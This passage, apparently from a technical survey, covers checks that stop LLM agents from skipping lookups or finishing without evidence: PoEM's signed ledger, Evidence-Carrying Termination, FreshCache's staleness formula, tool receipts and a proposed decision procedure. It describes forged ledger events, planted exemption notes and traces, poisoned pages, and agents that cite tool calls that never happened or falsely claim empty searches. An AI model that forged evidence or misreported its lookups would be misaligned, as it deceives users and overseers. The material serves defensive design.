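No reworded forgery succeeded in 300 trials on any of the three models, so the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 1.3% for each. This result follows largely from the design, because the code runs the check whenever it finds no matching event, regardless of the model's decision. The trials mainly confirm that the program works as intended.

Rahman and Kim also tried three attacks on PoEM itself. They wrote a false event to the ledger without the key, relied on a genuine event for a different subject, and planted a note claiming that the subject was exempt from checking. All three failed. The first two attacks succeeded against a simpler version of PoEM that ignored subjects and tags, so both features are necessary.

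PoEM never refused a skip that a genuine event supported. The check took 1.46 milliseconds with 1,000 events in the ledger, or 0.12% of the time one model call takes. With 100,000 events it took 150 milliseconds, because the code recomputes the whole chain each time. Storing the last verified tag could avoid most of this work. These times are for a ledger held in RAM, and a deployed system would also need to save it to disk and handle several agents writing at once.

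The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Its test on a LangChain agent covered medical records and shopping, with only three trials of each, and did not include question answering.

In the main tests, the agent chose between carrying out a named check and skipping it, so the code could always detect when the agent was proposing to skip. A ReAct agent issues *finish* without first proposing to skip a search. To use PoEM with such an agent, a builder has to run the check when the agent issues *finish* and tell the code which facts the answer depends on.

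### Checking the evidence when the agent tries to finish

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tests a check called Evidence-Carrying Termination. It starts from a trusted list of the parts an answer must have and the evidence each part needs. Before finishing, the agent must cite a logged tool result for every part. The code accepts the answer only if each cited result exists, comes from a successful call, and matches the required entity, attribute and date. It also recalculates the answer from those results.

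Liu introduced eight kinds of fault, such as a missing part or evidence about the wrong entity, into 36 synthetic tasks. The code accepted all 36 sound answers and none of the 288 faulty ones. A language model that read the whole record accepted 56 of the faulty answers and rejected 18 of the sound ones. The faults were mostly of the kinds that the code checks for, so its perfect score doesn't show how the code would handle unexpected problems.

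In another test, agents started 66 runs with some of the evidence missing. With Liu's check, none finished without support, compared with 40 with a reproduction of an existing controller. When runs that started with complete evidence are included, the agents reached a supported answer in 97 of 132 runs with the check and 92 of 132 with the controller. The check added an average of 2.3 seconds and about a quarter of a cent per run.

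Each task came with a list of required parts. For an open question, a model would have to write the list itself and might leave out a fact. Liu's code also accepts only receipts from the current task, so a stored trace can never replace a search. To allow reuse, a builder must decide which earlier lookups concern the same fact and how old those lookups may be.

### When two questions ask about the same fact

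In Rahman and Kim's medical-records task, each check is on a data source with a fixed identifier. Questions are harder to match. "Who manages Liverpool?" and "Who manages the club that plays at Anfield?" are about the same fact, but "Who owns Liverpool?" is about a different one, even though it differs from the first question by only one word.

Mansoor and colleagues' system, FreshCache, stores earlier answers, web pages and lists of search results. It reuses an answer only if the new question is similar enough to the earlier one and neither names an entity that the other lacks. They tested the entity check on 20 pairs of questions that were about different things but passed the system's similarity threshold. In one pair, with a similarity of 0.925, one question was about Georgia's rugby coach and the other was about the venue for a women's basketball tournament.

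The filter blocked 15 of the 20 pairs. It missed the other five because the software found no named entity in questions with unusual phrasing. All 20 pairs were mismatches, so the test doesn't measure how many good matches the filter rejects. It would probably reject the two questions about Liverpool's manager, because one names the club and the other names the stadium. It also couldn't distinguish a question about the club's manager from one about its owner, since both name only Liverpool.

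A better method is to record four things about each fact: the entity, the attribute, the date it applies to and the people it applies to. An earlier lookup can be reused only if all four match. An identifier such as a Wikipedia page is safer than a name for the entity, because the two regions called the High Plains have separate pages. Recording who the fact applies to would stop the agent from applying the London leave policy to a colleague in Paris. When Liu removed the check on scope, the code accepted 12 of 36 answers whose evidence had the wrong entity or date.

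If the match is doubtful, the code should search again, because a missed match adds only one search, while a false match can produce a wrong answer. The code should also keep the query and the address of the page the agent opened. Otherwise, the agent could label a search about Liverpool's stadium as a lookup of its manager, and the wrong label would stay in the ledger.

### How long a lookup stays fresh

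PoEM's events have a step number but no clock time, so an old lookup allows the agent to skip new ones indefinitely. Rahman and Kim acknowledge this and say that data that changes needs an expiry date or a new check. Adding the time to each event, and to the text that the tag covers, would let the code apply a freshness limit.

FreshCache shows one way to calculate that limit. It sorts questions into classes and gives each a half-life $h$, the time after which a page has an even chance of having changed. For a stored answer of age $t$, Mansoor and colleagues estimate the risk that it is stale as

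$$P(\text{stale}) = 1 - 2^{-1.5\,t/h}.$$

The factor of 1.5 is a fixed choice that makes answers expire sooner than the pages behind them. FreshCache reuses an answer only if this risk is at most 10%, which means

$$t \leq -\frac{h \log_2 0.9}{1.5} \approx 0.101\,h.$$

This limit is very short, partly because FreshCache treats a stored answer as stale after any change to the page's main text, even if the fact is still the same. Mansoor and colleagues had a small language model judge 396 changes, and it judged that only 34.3% would make the stored answer wrong. The table below applies the formula to four classes. Its last column counts only the changes that would make the answer wrong, assuming that they occur at a steady rate.

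| Class of question | Half-life | Freshness limit | Changes that affect the answer | Limit counting only those changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeless (history, definitions) | 22 days | 2.2 days | 1 of 22 | 49 days |
| Slow (companies, policies) | 16 days | 1.6 days | 11 of 53 | 7.8 days |
| Medium (news, finance) | 15 hours | 1.5 hours | 21 of 104 | 7.5 hours |
| Fast (live scores, prices) | 3 hours | 18 minutes | 42 of 126 | 55 minutes |

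The longer limits are rough estimates. The 49-day limit is based on only one change out of 22, and the 95% interval for that share would give limits from about ten days to nine months.

Limits based on one collection of pages may also fail on other questions. On DailyQA, a dataset of questions about sports, finance and current events, the version of FreshCache that uses these half-lives reused answers for 25.1% of questions. Its stale-error rate, which counts cases where the reused answer was wrong and a fresh search would have given the right one, was 16.3%. A version with a learned risk model did far better on FreshCache's own benchmark but reused almost no answers on DailyQA. A builder should therefore measure how often the answers to the agent's own questions change.

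How often an answer changes can vary over time. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) sorted 4,031 questions into twelve classes, from answers likely to change within an hour to answers that should never change. For 1,121 of the questions, the class depended on the circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table, for example, may change often during the Games but not between them. A fixed time limit on reusing a stored answer to this question would be too long during the Games or too short between them.

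Language models are not reliable at choosing these classes. When Piryani and colleagues tested six models without giving them examples, the best one matched the dataset's label only 40.3% of the time. The highest score was 76.1% when answers within one class of the label also counted as correct. A language model produced the labels, and people agreed with about three-quarters of those in a sample.

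*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) describes a classifier for a simpler task, recognising questions whose answers don't change. The classifier mistook lasting facts for changeable ones twice as often as the reverse. The first error is safer here because it usually leads only to an extra search.

A program can also check with a web server whether a page has changed since a given date. When Mansoor and colleagues tried this on 53 servers, only 11.3% returned a response saying the page was unchanged, and nearly all the rest sent the full page again. The requests took 565 milliseconds on average. The program will therefore usually have to fetch the page again and compare it with a stored copy.

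### Storing the passage with the conclusion

A fresh lookup of the right fact may still have returned nothing useful, or the agent may have misread the result. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) therefore uses signed receipts for tool calls. Each receipt includes the time, the number of results, some facts from the output, and hashes of the input and output (short codes that change if the text changes). After the model answers, a program compares the model's claims with the receipts.

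In a test with deliberately inserted errors, this program caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. It added less than 15 milliseconds per answer. Errors that agents make in ordinary use may be harder to catch. The signature formula leaves out the number of results and the extracted facts, so a builder who copies it should add them.

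The store needs to contain the source passage itself, because a hash can confirm that the passage is unchanged but can't be used to recover it. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) describes a system that links each claim to an exact stretch of source text by that text's hash, position and wording.

If the passage is stored beside the conclusion, a later agent can check that it supports the conclusion without a new search. That check would expose a misreading in the original run. It would also close the gap in PoEM, because a planted trace with the wrong name for Liverpool's manager would contradict the passage saved by the trusted code. If the program fetches the page again, it can look for the same passage and ignore edits elsewhere.

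A stored passage may be quoted accurately from a source that is false. An attacker might have planted the page, for example, as in PoisonedRAG. Liu notes the same limit in Evidence-Carrying Termination, which confirms that the logged evidence supports an answer but not that the evidence is true. Searching again may return the same false page, so an important fact needs a second source that doesn't rely on the first.

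Keeping the evidence also adds to the cost. In WikiTrace, each task cost 1.17 times as much when the agent had access to the source runs as when it had only the same lessons. Lee and colleagues note that a link lets an agent check a lesson but doesn't itself verify the lesson. The code should therefore require the comparison before it accepts an earlier lookup, instead of leaving the agent to decide whether to open the source.

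### A decision procedure

A builder can combine these measures into one procedure. The studies above tested only parts of it, so the full procedure needs its own test with clean and poisoned runs.

Each time a lookup runs, the trusted code should add the following to the ledger, with a tag that covers all of it:

- the entity, attribute, date and people that the fact applies to
- the query, the page address and the passage
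- the time of the lookup and whether it succeeded

When a new question arrives, the program should then take these steps:

1. **List the facts that the answer needs.** Do this before retrieving any traces, so that a trace can't shorten the list.
2. **Use retrieved traces only as examples.** Remove names, results and claims of completed checks, and keep the order of the searches.
3. **Look for a matching lookup.** For each fact, find a successful lookup in the ledger with the same entity, attribute, date and people. If there is none, search.
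4. **Check its age.** If the lookup is older than the freshness limit, search again.
5. **Check the passage.** If its tag is wrong or it doesn't support the claim, search again.
6. **Compare the costs.** Estimate the remaining chance of error, $p$. If a wrong answer would cost more than $c/(pr)$, search again, and use a second source if the page itself is in doubt.
7. **Accept the earlier lookup as a check.** Take the fact from the saved passage, not from the trace, and tell the user when the lookup took place.
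8. **Check again when the agent tries to finish.** Refuse the answer if any fact on the list has neither a new lookup nor an accepted earlier one. After a set number of attempts, let the agent finish but mark the facts it couldn't confirm.

The table applies the procedure to some of the earlier examples, assuming a freshness limit of one week for football managers.

| Stored trace | What the program does |
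|---|---|
| Genuine lookup of Liverpool's manager, one day old | Accepts it at step 7, unless a wrong answer would be costly |
| The same lookup, three months old | Searches again at step 4 |
| Forged claim that the agent checked Everton's manager | Searches at step 3, because the ledger has no such lookup |
| Planted trace with the wrong name for Liverpool's manager, beside a genuine recent lookup | Takes the name from the saved passage at step 7 |
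| Elevation of the wrong High Plains | Searches at step 3, because the entity is different |
| Accurate quotation from a false page | May accept it, unless step 6 calls for a second source |

Steps 3 to 7 serve only to save searches. If a search costs two cents and a wrong answer costs several dollars, a builder may do better without them. The agent would then use traces as examples, look up every fact on the list, and still run the check in step 8. It would need a log of the current run, but not a lasting ledger, freshness limits or a way to match questions. The full procedure makes more sense when searches are slow or expensive, or when many people ask about the same stable facts.
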